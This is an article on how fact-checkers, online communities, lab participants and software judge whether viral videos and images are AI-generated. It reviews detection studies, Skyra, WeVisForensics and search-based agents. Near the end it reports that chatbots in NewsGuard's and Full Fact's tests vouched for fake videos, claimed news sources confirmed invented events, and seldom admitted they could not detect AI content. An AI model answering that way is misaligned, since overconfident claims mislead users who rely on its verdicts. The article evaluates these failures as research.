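These figures call for caution. Three of the four authors work for Full Fact and were studying its output. The articles cover images and audio as well as video, and audio is especially hard to judge because a skilled human impersonator may have recorded it. The articles also predate the public SynthID detector, which should make watermarks a more common source of evidence. Most important, Full Fact doesn't publish every investigation and may drop inconclusive ones, so the sample probably underrepresents clips for which a checker had suspicions but no proof.

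### A label at Gordon's Bay

In two checks from November 2026, decisive evidence appeared beside much weaker evidence. On November 23, an account on the social network Threads posted a video of huge waves sweeping over the beachfront at Gordon's Bay, South Africa. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows 'Powerful Waves' Hitting Gordon's Bay, South Africa* (2026) traced it to a TikTok copy from three days earlier that lacked the Threads account's logo and text. TikTok's label on that copy read "Contains AI-generated media".

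The verdict rested on the TikTok label. A checker who relied only on the SynthID detector, which found nothing, would have learned very little. TikTok lets uploaders label their own videos and also adds some labels itself, and Lead Stories does not say who added this one. An uploader's admission would be very strong evidence, but an automatic label is only as reliable as the method behind it.

Lead Stories also listed several oddities. Cars sat on what looked like houses, and there were more cars all over the beachfront but no people. Water gathered around the buildings without visibly damaging them. Searches found no established news outlet reporting such waves that month.

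Without the label, these clues would have left considerable doubt about whether AI had made the video. Real floods do carry cars onto roofs, and people flee from them. If the video showed a real flood somewhere else, that would also explain the lack of local news. A high tide had threatened property and vehicles at Gordon's Bay in September 2023, so a flood there was plausible, and an old recording was an obvious possibility. Lead Stories compared the video with footage of that tide and found that it did not match, which ruled out one likely source of recycled footage but left many others. The water's behavior was the best visible clue, since it counts against a real flood anywhere. From the evidence other than the label, the caption was probably false, and "likely AI-generated" would have been a fair verdict on the video.

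### A watermark at the Kerch bridge

A week earlier, the Instagram account SUETA had posted a video that supposedly showed the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea after a Ukrainian drone attack on November 16. The caption described a damaged road surface and a deformed arch. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) found a SynthID watermark, which showed that Google's AI had made or edited the video.

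The watermark was the most direct evidence, but this case depended on it less. Lead Stories compared the video with an Associated Press photograph of the bridge. The real crossing has a separate railroad bridge, but the video showed a different structure in its place that seemed to carry cars. The damage also changed from one scene to the next.

The first mismatch is strong evidence that the video doesn't show the Kerch bridge, because a drone can't turn a railroad bridge into a road bridge. The video could still show a different bridge, but the changing damage makes that much less likely, unless someone edited together footage from several places or times. A careful checker without access to the SynthID detector could reasonably have called the video "almost certainly" generated.

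The other two clues added less. News outlets had not published the video or pictures of the same damage, but that was weak evidence, as it was for the Riyadh tower video. Hive Moderation, the commercial detector that Lead Stories used in both cases, rated the bridge video 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. The score is the software's own and does not mean that only two in 1,000 such verdicts are wrong. Puente told Adnkronos that an online tool had rated a scanned photograph of him from 2006 as 100% AI.

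War footage may be especially difficult for such software. The chief executive of ZeroGPT, another detection company, told NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation, that resizing, compression, blur and high contrast can cause false alarms. He added that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities.

### From suspicion to a verdict

Professional fact-checkers often start a check for reasons other than an implausible scene, and often base the verdict mainly on other evidence. According to Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, the factors Full Fact considers when choosing claims include whether a claim concerns a matter of public debate, whether it could harm people, how widely it has spread, and whether Facebook or Instagram users have flagged it. A plausible clip can meet all of these criteria. Some users presumably flag clips because they find them hard to believe, so implausibility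 may still lead to many checks indirectly.

Looking for real-world implausibility is most clearly useful in the first minute of a check. GIJN's guide divides its advice by the time available. The 30-second checks include whether the season fits the date, whether any vehicle or device is too modern, and whether the buildings suit the place. The guide advises reporters with five minutes to compare the clip with facts they can look up, and to seek other angles and expert help for an important story. The quick checks help a reporter decide what to look up, so someone who notices that a bridge looks wrong knows to find a photograph of it.

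None of the nine kinds of evidence in the Full Fact figures is simply that a scene seems unlikely. The two closest are conflict with a verified reality and lack of corroboration. Each appears in more than half of the articles, but both require a checker to compare the claim with something specific. In an article about a picture of a satellite supposedly brought down by an Iranian missile, Full Fact considered what other people should have observed. It noted that there were no reports of such an attack, and that it would probably have left debris in space that companies and governments could detect.

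Researchers who need reliable labels set an even stricter standard. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) collects 600 AI images and 638 real photographs that circulated online. It accepts an image as AI-made or AI-edited only if reviewers can point to a disclosure, an original photograph, a generation mark or an investigation of that particular image, so a false claim attached to the image is not enough.

Reasoning about plausibility can therefore do much to help checkers show that a story is false, especially once they find a specific mismatch with a photograph, a record or a timetable. It is much less useful for showing that AI made the video. For that, checkers mostly rely on a mark, an admission or a flaw that no camera would produce. Without any of these, they can often justify saying only that the video is "likely" AI-generated.

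## How viewers and online communities judge authenticity

Fact-checkers can spend hours comparing a clip with photographs, records and earlier copies, but most viewers have only a few seconds and their own sense of what is normal. Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum, post pictures and videos and argue about whether AI made them. Anyone who says a post is AI-generated has to explain why. Elmas (2026) studied a year of these arguments in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*.

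### A community's verdicts

The forum has two kinds of posts. In a "guess" post, the poster knows whether the content is AI-generated and is testing the others. In a "help" post, the poster doesn't know and wants advice. A bot has run the forum's scoring since May 2025. Twelve hours after a post appears, the bot publishes a score from 0 (everyone thinks the post is real) to 1 (everyone thinks it is AI-generated). For guess posts, it also privately asks the poster for the answer and then publishes it.

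Of 898 guess posts, 285 had both a score and an answer. If a score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "AI", the community was right on 72.3% of them. It was more likely to mistake a real post for AI than the reverse. It wrongly flagged 55 of the 166 real posts (33%) and missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated ones (20%).

These figures give a likelihood ratio of 2.4, within the range of 1.3 to 2.6 for single viewers in recent laboratory tests. The forum's task was harder in one respect, because people choose guess posts to fool other members. But only 44 of the 285 posts were videos, and most of the rest were photographs. The community caught 18 of the 21 fake videos and wrongly flagged 8 of the 23 real ones, but this sample is too small to show whether it judges video better than photographs. Posters also supplied an answer for only 37% of guess posts, and those who did may have been the most confident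 about their material.

Single comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time, compared with 72% for the community's score on a matched set of posts. When a post had at least four such comments, the majority view among them was right 85% of the time, but this result is based on only 27 posts. Commenters also read one another, so their opinions are not independent, and one person who finds the original can settle the matter for everyone.

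### What people argue from

To study commenters' reasons, Elmas selected comments that contained a verdict and a word such as "because". Language models sorted 10,745 of them by type of argument. Since February 2026 the bot has also written a short summary of each thread's arguments, and the models sorted 821 of these summaries the same way.

| Type of argument | Comments using it | Of these, verdict "AI" | Summaries using it | Of these, verdict "AI" |
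|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail seen or heard | 70.5% | 58.5% | 68.8% | 57.9% |
| Context | 20.7% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 30.1% |
| Consistency between frames or images | 10.4% | 48.3% | 13.4% | 50.9% |
| Knowledge of AI tools | 8.1% | 37.8% | 11.4% | 40.4% |
| Personal expertise in the subject | 4.4% | 34.9% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Provenance | 3.9% | 31.7% | 20.6% | 27.2% |
| All | | 53.1% | | 44.7% |

The first row covers much more than visual artifacts. About a quarter of its comments named a rendering failure such as blurring or warping. Others objected to impossible objects or settings (22%), the way things moved (19%) or how people and animals behaved (13%). Under the instructions given to the models, even the remark that giraffes usually go in pairs counts as a visible detail, although it is a claim about the world. So the 70.5% is not the share of commenters who were looking for flaws left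 by a generator.

"Context" covers whether the scene could happen, who would make such a clip and why. A typical argument is "why is there no other footage?" The category was hard to apply. When two people labeled the same 150 comments, their agreement about which ones argued from context had a kappa of only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for provenance, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On the same comments, the models found only 52% of the context arguments, and 39% of the comments they marked as context were something else. Elmas deliberately included comments on which the models disagreed, so the labels are probably better on ordinary ones.

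### From comments to summaries

In single comments, people who argued from context concluded "AI" slightly more often than commenters in general, but in the summaries the same kind of argument leaned strongly towards "real". Elmas suggests that complaints about an implausible scene are easy to make and tend to cancel out, while explanations of why a strange scene is genuine remain. For example, somebody may recognize the place or know how the machine in the picture works. This is a reasonable explanation, because one good answer can fully resolve an objection, as the longer copy of the lion-cub video did by showing other people filming.

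However, the comments and summaries come from different material. The comments span the whole year, but the summaries began in February 2026. Of the 821 summaries, 774 concern help posts, which have no confirmed answer. People may be especially likely to ask for help with real footage that looks odd. The summaries were also written by software, which may be biased toward arguments that sound conclusive.

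Provenance appeared in 3.9% of comments and 20.6% of summaries. We would expect some increase because a summary covers a whole thread. If six commenters each had an independent 3.9% chance of checking the source, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.961⁶, or 21%, of threads. By the same calculation, context arguments would rise from 20.7% to 75%, but they rose only to 22.7%. The summaries therefore favored provenance over other arguments.

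The figure for comments is low partly because the rules of guess posts forbid members from revealing the answer, and linking to the source would often reveal it. Some members may also regard looking up the answer as cheating. People could probably check provenance far more often than they did here.

Elmas describes provenance as highly diagnostic, which agrees with fact-checkers' experience. But the study's main results record only which verdict each kind of argument supported, not how often commenters who used it were right. They therefore can't show whether context is a better guide than visible details.

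### More suspicion without more skill

Over the year, the odds that the community would call a real post AI-generated grew by about 16% a month. The odds that it would catch an AI-generated post grew by about 14% a month, although this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.056). Elmas writes in the introduction that accuracy declined, but the change was not statistically significant. Members seem to have become more willing to call posts AI-generated without getting better at distinguishing them from real ones.

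The measure d′, the distance between a viewer's average suspicion of generated and real clips, separates these two changes. It can be calculated from the two rates:

d′ = z(share of generated items caught) − z(share of real items flagged)

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. For r/RealOrAI, d′ is about 1.27. If members became suspicious enough to catch 90% of AI-generated posts instead of 80%, and their d′ stayed the same, they would also flag about half of the real posts instead of a third. The likelihood ratio of a flag would fall from 2.4 to 1.8, so a verdict of "AI" would be weaker evidence even though the community would catch more fakes.

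People's reports of their own suspicion can be misleading. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), a study of still images, asked participants which answer they favored when they couldn't decide. Seventy percent of those who had judged everyday scenes said "AI-generated", as did 89% of those who had judged special scenarios. Yet the second group had accepted most of the AI-generated images as real, recognizing only 40%. Sarfraz and colleagues also report a bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but half of their clips were AI-generated and participants labeled slightly fewer than half that way.

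### When a politician says something unlikely

Earlier experiments examined a narrower question, whether a politician would plausibly say a particular thing. In *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024), 829 participants received a politician's speech as text or video, either authentic or forged to include a radical right-wing populist message. They had difficulty telling the deepfake from the related authentic video. When they expressed doubt, they were more likely to do so because the content was far from reality than because of technical glitches.

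In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) varied how plausible the deepfakes were. In July 2022 they showed 601 US adults one of four videos of Nancy Pelosi. One was authentic, one was a plausible deepfake in which she said that Democrats and Republicans should come closer together, and two were implausible deepfakes in which she attacked her own party or praised its opponents. Participants wrote down their thoughts, and nobody mentioned authenticity to them beforehand.

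About 70% of those who saw the plausible deepfake accepted it as authentic, compared with 38.5% for the implausible ones. Their comments differed too:

| What participants mentioned | Plausible deepfake | Implausible deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pelosi was insincere | 40.0% | 29.6% |
| The video looked artificial or manipulated | 15.6% | 41.8% |
| The views did not match her real positions | 5.8% | 47.1% |

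The second row is the most surprising. Hameleers and colleagues made all the deepfakes from the same real footage, and participants rated the videos as similar in quality but complained of an artificial look far more often when the words were implausible. The likelier explanation is that people who doubted the message began to look for flaws, or to see flaws that weren't there, although the lip movements may have matched some scripts better than others. If the doubt came first, a viewer who says "the mouth looks wrong" may have started by thinking that Pelosi would never say this. Some of the visible details that r/RealOrAI's members cite could also come from such doubts.

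*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) cites two studies in which participants rarely attributed their judgments to specific visual features. In one, participants noticed the artifacts but seldom connected them with manipulation. The reasons people give may therefore not reliably show what made them suspicious.

The Pelosi experiment is good evidence that implausibility makes viewers suspicious. It doesn't show that implausibility helps them distinguish fakes from real recordings, because it included no authentic video of Pelosi saying something surprising. If viewers would also have rejected such a video about 60% of the time, their suspicion would not have helped them identify fakes. The insincerity row shows that viewers can also accept an unusual speech as real by deciding that the politician said it but didn't mean it.

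### Transcript, sound and picture

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) tested how much the content of a speech alone reveals about whether it is real in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*. They ran five experiments, which they later updated with 2023 software. The main set contained 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. Participants received a speech as a transcript, a sound recording, a silent video or a video with sound.

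In the first experiment, 501 people knew that half of the speeches were fake and learned the answer after each one. In the third, 1,006 people were not told the proportion of fakes or given the answers, and every fake used a synthetic voice instead of an actor's. In the fifth, 200 people wrote down whatever came to mind, and the researchers counted how many comments expressed suspicion of fabrication.

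| Format | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, third experiment | Fakes suspected unprompted | Real speeches suspected unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32.4% | 6.0% |

People who read only transcripts did slightly better than guessing. Another 41,313 people who found the first experiment online on their own judged only 43% of transcripts correctly. Accuracy rose sharply when people could see and hear the speaker, so Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said.

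The unprompted comments are probably closer to everyday viewing. When people weren't asked about authenticity, they expressed no suspicion about two thirds of the fake videos. But when they did suspect a video, their suspicion was fairly good evidence that it was fake, with a likelihood ratio of 5.4. People rarely doubted a transcript based on its wording alone, and those doubts were weak evidence, with a ratio of only 1.5.

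These results need not conflict with the finding that content causes more doubt than glitches do, because Hameleers and colleagues measured why people doubted videos, while Groh and colleagues measured whether people's doubts were correct. An unlikely statement can make many people suspicious without making them accurate, since politicians do say unlikely things and forgers can write plausible statements. In the second experiment, which added videos from another study, the real video that people misjudged most often was a hot-mic conversation between Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev. The deepfake that fooled the most people showed Trump speaking of his phenomenal respect for women.

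Transcripts also make it hard to judge authenticity from context, because they leave out the date, place and audience and give people nothing to look up. The experiments therefore show that a sense of what a politician would say is weak evidence by itself, but they don't show how well people would do if they could check.

Suspicion can also change easily without people getting better at detecting fakes. Seeing an obvious deepfake beforehand raised unprompted suspicion of fake speeches by 7.4 percentage points and of real ones by 6.3. In the third experiment, 20% of the speeches were fake for some people and 80% for others, and neither group was told the share. People who received mostly fakes called both real and fake speeches fake somewhat less often than the other group did, although the higher share of fakes would have justified doing so more often.

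In the fourth experiment, 206 people judged whether a voice belonged to the president or to an actor. They said "actor" 55% of the time when they heard only the sound, and 45% of the time when the same voices accompanied genuine footage of the president, but their overall accuracy stayed at about 80%. The footage made people trust every voice more, including the false ones, so a genuine scene can make a false element in the same clip more convincing.

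### Political liking

People might also accept or reject a clip because of how they feel about the person in it. Most of the evidence for this comes from written news. Groh and colleagues cite research in which people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their own party. The pattern may not carry over to video, where viewers can also judge a face and voice.

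When Hameleers and colleagues tested viewers with the Pelosi videos, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to accept a deepfake, and neither group was significantly better at telling the deepfakes from the authentic video. Only 4.1% of comments rejected the message out of dislike for Pelosi, while 36.2% gave reasons about truth or authenticity.

This null result is weak evidence that political feelings don't matter. The estimated odds ratio for the difference between the parties in telling fake from real was 0.3, but its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 1.6, so a large partisan difference would fit the data almost as well as none. The experiment also used only one politician. Its implausible scripts had her attack her own side or praise the other, so neither party had a simple reason to want the video to be true.

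Dislike of a speaker may also affect how plausible a video seems. One participant wrote, "I don't believe for a second that she would say something like this," and explained that Pelosi had no respect for Trump or the country. The participant seems to have judged whether the speech fit the speaker, relying on a hostile view of her. Somebody with a similar view might readily believe a fake in which she says something disgraceful. Judgments about what a person "would never do" are therefore most likely to be biased when the viewer has strong feelings about that person.

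Viewers who recognize a deepfake may still be influenced by it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a later study by Hameleers's team in which deepfakes reduced support for the targeted politicians even when viewers realized the videos were fake.

### Training and added context

If people reason badly by default, training might help, but suspicion can look like skill when most of the test videos are fake. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, from about 51%. The test had 25 deepfakes and only four real videos, so someone who called every video fake would have scored 86%. The training could have raised accuracy simply by making people more suspicious.

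*A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found that training in health media literacy made US adults more skeptical of inaccurate written news about cancer, but also of accurate news. Advice about AI pictures can improve people's judgment of them, according to *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*. However, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) point out in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* that in earlier studies such advice also led people to reject more real images.

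Geissler and colleagues tried to avoid this side effect. They divided 1,200 US adults between a control group and five short forms of training:

- Written tips about common errors.
- The same tips with example pictures.
- A game in which people clicked on the errors.
- Practice on ten images, with the answer after each one.
- An explanation of how image generators work.

All participants then judged ten AI-generated images and five real ones, and the researchers scored the two kinds separately. The training improved recognition of AI-generated images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones. This result is much better evidence of increased skill than a single accuracy figure from a test made up mostly of fakes.

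The first four tips dealt with flaws in the picture: anatomical errors, a too-perfect look, objects that don't work, and breaches of physics such as wrong shadows. Only the fifth dealt with scenarios that are unlikely, culturally wrong or historically inaccurate, and its example was the AI-generated image of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. Every group that received tips got all five, so the effect of the fifth can't be separated from that of the others.

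None of the five groups learned to check a source. Geissler and colleagues considered reverse image search and similar methods too slow and demanding for everyday use. They asked participants afterwards whether they had looked up any images, to make sure people relied on the training. That makes sense for measuring what people can see in a picture, but it leaves out the checks that professional fact-checkers depend on most. Researchers have taught these checks, including lateral reading, mainly for written misinformation.

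Another approach is to tell viewers the result of a check. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) showed 1,018 Dutch participants AI-generated images with false claims about climate change or immigration. Some images carried a notice that the picture was AI-generated and the post was misleading. The notice came from an automated system, a fact-checker or other users (a "community note").

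Overall, the three sources did not differ significantly in how much they reduced belief in the image or the claim. For immigration, community notes worked best, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. So people with strong political views did respond to corrections, and the source seems to have mattered. But the experiment gave people a verdict rather than evidence to weigh for themselves. It also included no real images, so it can't show whether notices help people tell real images from fake ones.

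### Looking against knowing

The most relevant experiment would train some people to look for visual flaws and others to check context, then test both groups on the same real and generated clips. No one seems to have run it yet. The nearest substitute is a survey by Chen and Goh (2026), *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, which asked 195 adults aged 21 to 40 to judge short videos of public figures. Half the videos were authentic, and half were deepfakes that swapped faces or altered speech and expressions. Each person judged four videos and ticked the clues they had used, which could be visual, audible or based on knowledge. Knowledge included what they knew of the person, outside sources and intuition.

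Participants caught 72% of the fakes and flagged 21% of the real videos, a likelihood ratio of 3.4. In most cases they said they had used all three kinds of clue, so very few judgments rested on one kind alone:

| Clues used | Fakes caught | Real videos called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 6 of 6 | 7 of 8 |
| Knowledge only | 6 of 9 | 1 of 12 |
| Visual and knowledge | 37 of 39 | 9 of 18 |
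| All three kinds | 71% of 312 | 18% of 294 |

People who relied only on what they saw called almost everything fake, while those who relied only on knowledge were more selective. This is consistent with looking for flaws mainly making people more suspicious and knowledge helping them tell real from fake, but the first two rows contain only 35 judgments, and people chose their own methods. Someone who has noticed a strange mouth will naturally tick "visual" and answer "fake", however well the method works. Across all the judgments, Chen and Goh found that the number of kinds of clue people used had no significant effect on how well they caught deepfakes. It did affect how well they recognized real videos, but no two groups differed significantly when compared directly.

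A proper test would assign the methods at random and include both surprising real clips and plausible fakes, because a sense of what is normal misleads people about both. It would also need to let some participants search for other footage and earlier copies. Otherwise, it would again test only judgments based on whether a scene seems unlikely, which were barely better than guessing in Groh's transcripts.

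## Software that reasons about the scene and its context

Some software that reasons about whether a scene makes sense receives only the clip and uses what it learned in training to identify whatever seems wrong. Other systems search the web for earlier copies, other footage and news reports, then compare the clip with what they find. Given only the Evin Prison clip, a model might flag the bare shrubs because Tehran is green in June, but it would need a search to find the 2023 photograph.

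Hou and colleagues argue that a detector should treat a video as a set of claims about who was where and when, and what happened to them, and check whether those claims are true. A model cannot check them from memory if the event happened after its training ended.

### How Skyra looks for flaws

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Skyra*, describe a model that only looks at the clip. They built it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, and trained it to name each flaw, say when it occurs and draw a box around it. Their list of flaws has two main groups:

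| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level forgery | Texture | A fence whose bars twist together |
| | Color and light | Brightness that jumps for no reason |
| | Camera motion | Erratic zooming |
| Violation of laws | Objects | A runner who vanishes in mid-stride |
| | Interactions | A barbell that passes through a head |
| | Movement | A horse whose hind legs slide in parallel |
| | Causality | Spilled milk that leaves no trace on the table |
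| | Common sense | A hand with six fingers, or illegible text |

The "common sense" category covers only bodies, objects and lettering with the wrong structure, so its name is misleading. Nothing in the list concerns whether an event is likely, why anyone would film it or whether the place exists. Li and colleagues found that 82.8% of the flaws Skyra cited were violations of laws, and they take this as a sign that it reasons about meaning instead of relying on traces left by generators. But the most common flaw was a distorted shape, which most viewers would call a visual artifact.

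The training had four steps:

1. The team had AI models describe real clips and gave the descriptions to video generators, so that the real and generated clips showed similar scenes.
2. Twenty-five annotators compared each generated clip with its real counterpart. They recorded the type, time and position of every flaw, and marked what the real clip showed instead.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded these notes into step-by-step reasoning, which Skyra learned to imitate.
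4. Skyra then judged clips by itself, and a program rewarded its answers.

The reward in the last step was

R = 0.8v + 0.2 ln(1 + n)

Here v is 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a miss and −0.2 for a false alarm, and n is the number of flaws or inspected regions that the answer lists, up to three. Without the penalty for false alarms, accuracy fell from 91% to 76%, because Skyra flagged almost half of the real clips as fake. Li and colleagues explain that a single flaw is enough to call a clip fake, whereas calling it real means ruling out every flaw.

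### Skyra on unfamiliar clips

Skyra's accuracy on its makers' own benchmark was 91.0%, compared with about 54% for GPT-4.1-mini and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It fell only slightly, from 93.6% to 89.8%, on generators that Skyra had not trained on. A different collection, GenVideo, was much harder. The published accuracy and detection rates also make it possible to work out the false alarms, since each test had equal numbers of real and generated clips:

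| Test | Accuracy | Generated clips caught | Real clips flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark | 91% | 88% | 6% | 14 |
| The same clips, compressed | 81% | 89% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GenVideo | 72% | 46% | 2% | 22 |
| GenVideo, after more training | 91% | 88% | 6% | 15 |

Skyra missed more than half of the fakes in GenVideo, although they came from older generators. Many of those clips are almost still, which leaves few chances for an object to vanish or move wrongly. Further training on 2,200 GenVideo clips fixed most of this. Compression is a more serious problem for anyone checking viral video, because it more than quadrupled the number of real clips that Skyra flagged as fake. It may blur real objects enough to make them look distorted.

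Skyra did far worse in an independent test by Du, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *WeVisForensics*. Its accuracy averaged 55% on clips from six generators. On Sora 2 clips it was 50.6%, compared with 91.0% in the original study. Du and colleagues were presenting a rival system and may not have used Skyra under the best conditions. Even so, a 40-point gap on the same generator means the original figure is a poor guide to how Skyra will do on new clips.

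### Separate inspectors

WeVisForensics, the rival system, also relies only on the clip, but it divides the work among several models. A main model views up to 16 frames from the whole video and selects what to examine more closely. It can then call separate models to check appearance, physical consistency, common sense or on-screen text in a chosen part of the video. Each of these models reports a problem, no problem or an inconclusive result. The main model can also call two tools that analyze speech. After at most four calls in total, it classifies the video.

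Its common-sense inspector comes closer to testing whether a scenario is plausible than Skyra's category does. It checks whether causes precede effects, whether objects suit their setting and whether people use them sensibly. The main model calls the inspector only if something specific looks odd, such as an animal doing a human's job.

WeVisForensics was right 88.0% of the time on the six generators, none of which it had trained on. It caught about 75% of the fakes and flagged none of the real clips. Du and colleagues also tested several models on 500 generated clips that contained a common-sense fault, mixed with 500 real ones:

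| System | Accuracy on clips with a common-sense fault | Average accuracy on the six generators |
|---|---|---|
| WeVisForensics | 98.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the general model it is built on | 94.4% | 64.9% |
| Skyra | 86.9% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.4% | 52.2% |

Qwen3.5-4B is a small model with no special training in detection, yet it identified almost all of the absurd scenes. It scored much lower on clips from the six generators, which suggests that most of those clips contain nothing absurd. If so, a model with better common sense would still miss many of them.

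### Systems that search for evidence

A system that searches can test a plausible clip as well as an absurd one. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Post*, describe AgentFact, which checks social media posts that combine text with a still image:

1. It plans which statements to verify and what to search for.
2. It searches the web, keeps the relevant passages and rates each source as reliable, unreliable, satirical or unsure.
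3. It runs a reverse image search and sorts the matches into near-copies, other pictures of the same event and unrelated pictures.
4. It compares the image with those matches to find alterations, compares the caption with the text of the pages, and runs a deepfake detector.
5. It reasons through the evidence and gives a verdict that cites a source for each point, or searches again if it needs more.

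In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for video. A model lists the people, places and events in sampled frames and marks anything that may be synthetic, so that it doesn't search for something invented. It then writes a query and compares the clip with a few frames from each video it finds. If they seem to show the same event, it compares more frames and notes the differences. It then decides whether the differences explain the deception or it should search again. Six rounds worked best, because further searches returned irrelevant videos that misled the model.

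The test used 222 misleading videos. Professional editors had made 150 of them by cutting, reordering or combining real footage, and the other 72 contained AI-generated faces, objects or segments. Each video had three to five false points for the system to identify. With GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, the system found 61.4% of the points. It found 82 to 99% when editors had combined several sources, but only 11 to 17% when the false material was AI-generated. It fully explained four of the 72 AI-altered videos.

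This task requires more than deciding whether AI was involved, because the system had to say what was false. Three researchers who could also search found 57.5% of the points in a smaller set of 54 videos. The models often flagged an AI-generated segment as out of place but attributed it to another real video. The benchmark does not include wholly generated clips, which would be even harder for this method because they have no original to find.

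### How much searching adds

Yu and colleagues kept only videos whose manipulation GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to identify by looking. The 61.4% is therefore almost entirely a gain from searching. That gain would be smaller on ordinary fakes, because a model could catch some of them by looking. Searching also caused some false alarms. The system flagged 5% of 60 authentic videos with Claude Opus 4.6 and 16.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

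*MM-VeriAgent* (2026) measures how much different tools help on a more general set of misinformation. Removing the tools that verify text lowered the system's accuracy at detecting misinformation only slightly, from 83.2% to 81.7%. When the system also had to identify the source of the error, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.1%. Removing the tools that compare text with pictures had a larger effect, lowering the two figures to 79.9% and 58.3%. Outside evidence may therefore help more with explaining what is wrong than with detecting that something is wrong.

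The quality of the evidence matters too. Xu and colleagues compared models that saw only a post with models that also received the evidence human fact-checkers had used. The evidence improved the verdicts and the explanations. A system that has to find its own evidence will gain less, because its search won't be perfect.

### Finding the place

Chatbots can also try to work out where a picture was taken. They usually describe the visible clues in words, search for those words and refine the search. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a test by Columbia University's Tow Center, which gave seven chatbots ten real news photographs. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly named all of the location, date and photographer. That is a demanding standard, and the chatbots were better at identifying places than dates or photographers.

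One photograph showed the floods in Valencia, Spain, in October 2024. Perplexity detected a Spanish license plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, and identified the place, date and photographer. Grok detected many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

A search based on a description can easily find the wrong picture. A ChatGPT model confused two kitchens with collapsed ceilings, one damaged by an earthquake in Morocco and the other by shelling in Ukraine. But for the videos in Yu's benchmark, text searches found the source 60% of the time, compared with 26% for Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. One likely reason is that search engines index a video's title and description more thoroughly than its individual frames.

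According to CJR, Bellingcat found that several ChatGPT models were better than Google Lens at geolocation. This helps with new pictures, which have no earlier copy to find. But recognizing a region doesn't show that a scene is real, because a generator can produce Spanish license plates and stucco walls. An investigator would still have to match particular buildings to a map or satellite image, as Bellingcat did for Minab.

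### NewsGuard's test of chatbots

Most people who ask software about a suspicious video use a general chatbot. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested three of these chatbots for NewsGuard. They used OpenAI's Sora to make 20 videos that supported known false claims, removed the visible watermarks with a free tool, and asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video.

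| Chatbot | Failures without a visible watermark | Failures with one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% |

Gemini's 78% is its failure rate, though some summaries misreport it as a success rate. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* says that Gemini "performed best at 78 percent", which is easy to misread. Gemini recognized only nine of the 40 fake videos as AI-generated. The failures include refusals to answer, so they don't all mean that a chatbot called a fake video real. The test included no real videos, so it didn't measure how often the chatbots would call a real video fake.

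When shown a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed the event or were consistent with it. Grok mistook a visible Sora watermark for the logo of "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist. The chatbots rarely disclosed that they could not detect AI-generated content. ChatGPT did so in only 2.5% of tests, although an OpenAI spokesman confirmed to NewsGuard that it lacks this ability.

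### Tests of later models

NewsGuard doesn't seem to have repeated this test on newer models. The Decoder thinks it probably tested Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Du reports a result of 52.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on clips from six generators, which suggests that a newer model did not solve the problem of detecting AI-generated video by looking at it.

The closest thing to a retest is a trial that Full Fact described in August 2026. Starting in February, its staff asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutral questions about the claims they were checking, then asked again after publishing each fact check. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, Grok accepted an AI-generated video of a woman in a niqab being told to leave a Tesco supermarket. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane.

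Of the 39 errors, 33 came before publication and six afterward. This is good evidence that chatbots improve once a reliable article exists, and several cited Full Fact's work. But they were then repeating someone else's verdict rather than judging the clip themselves.

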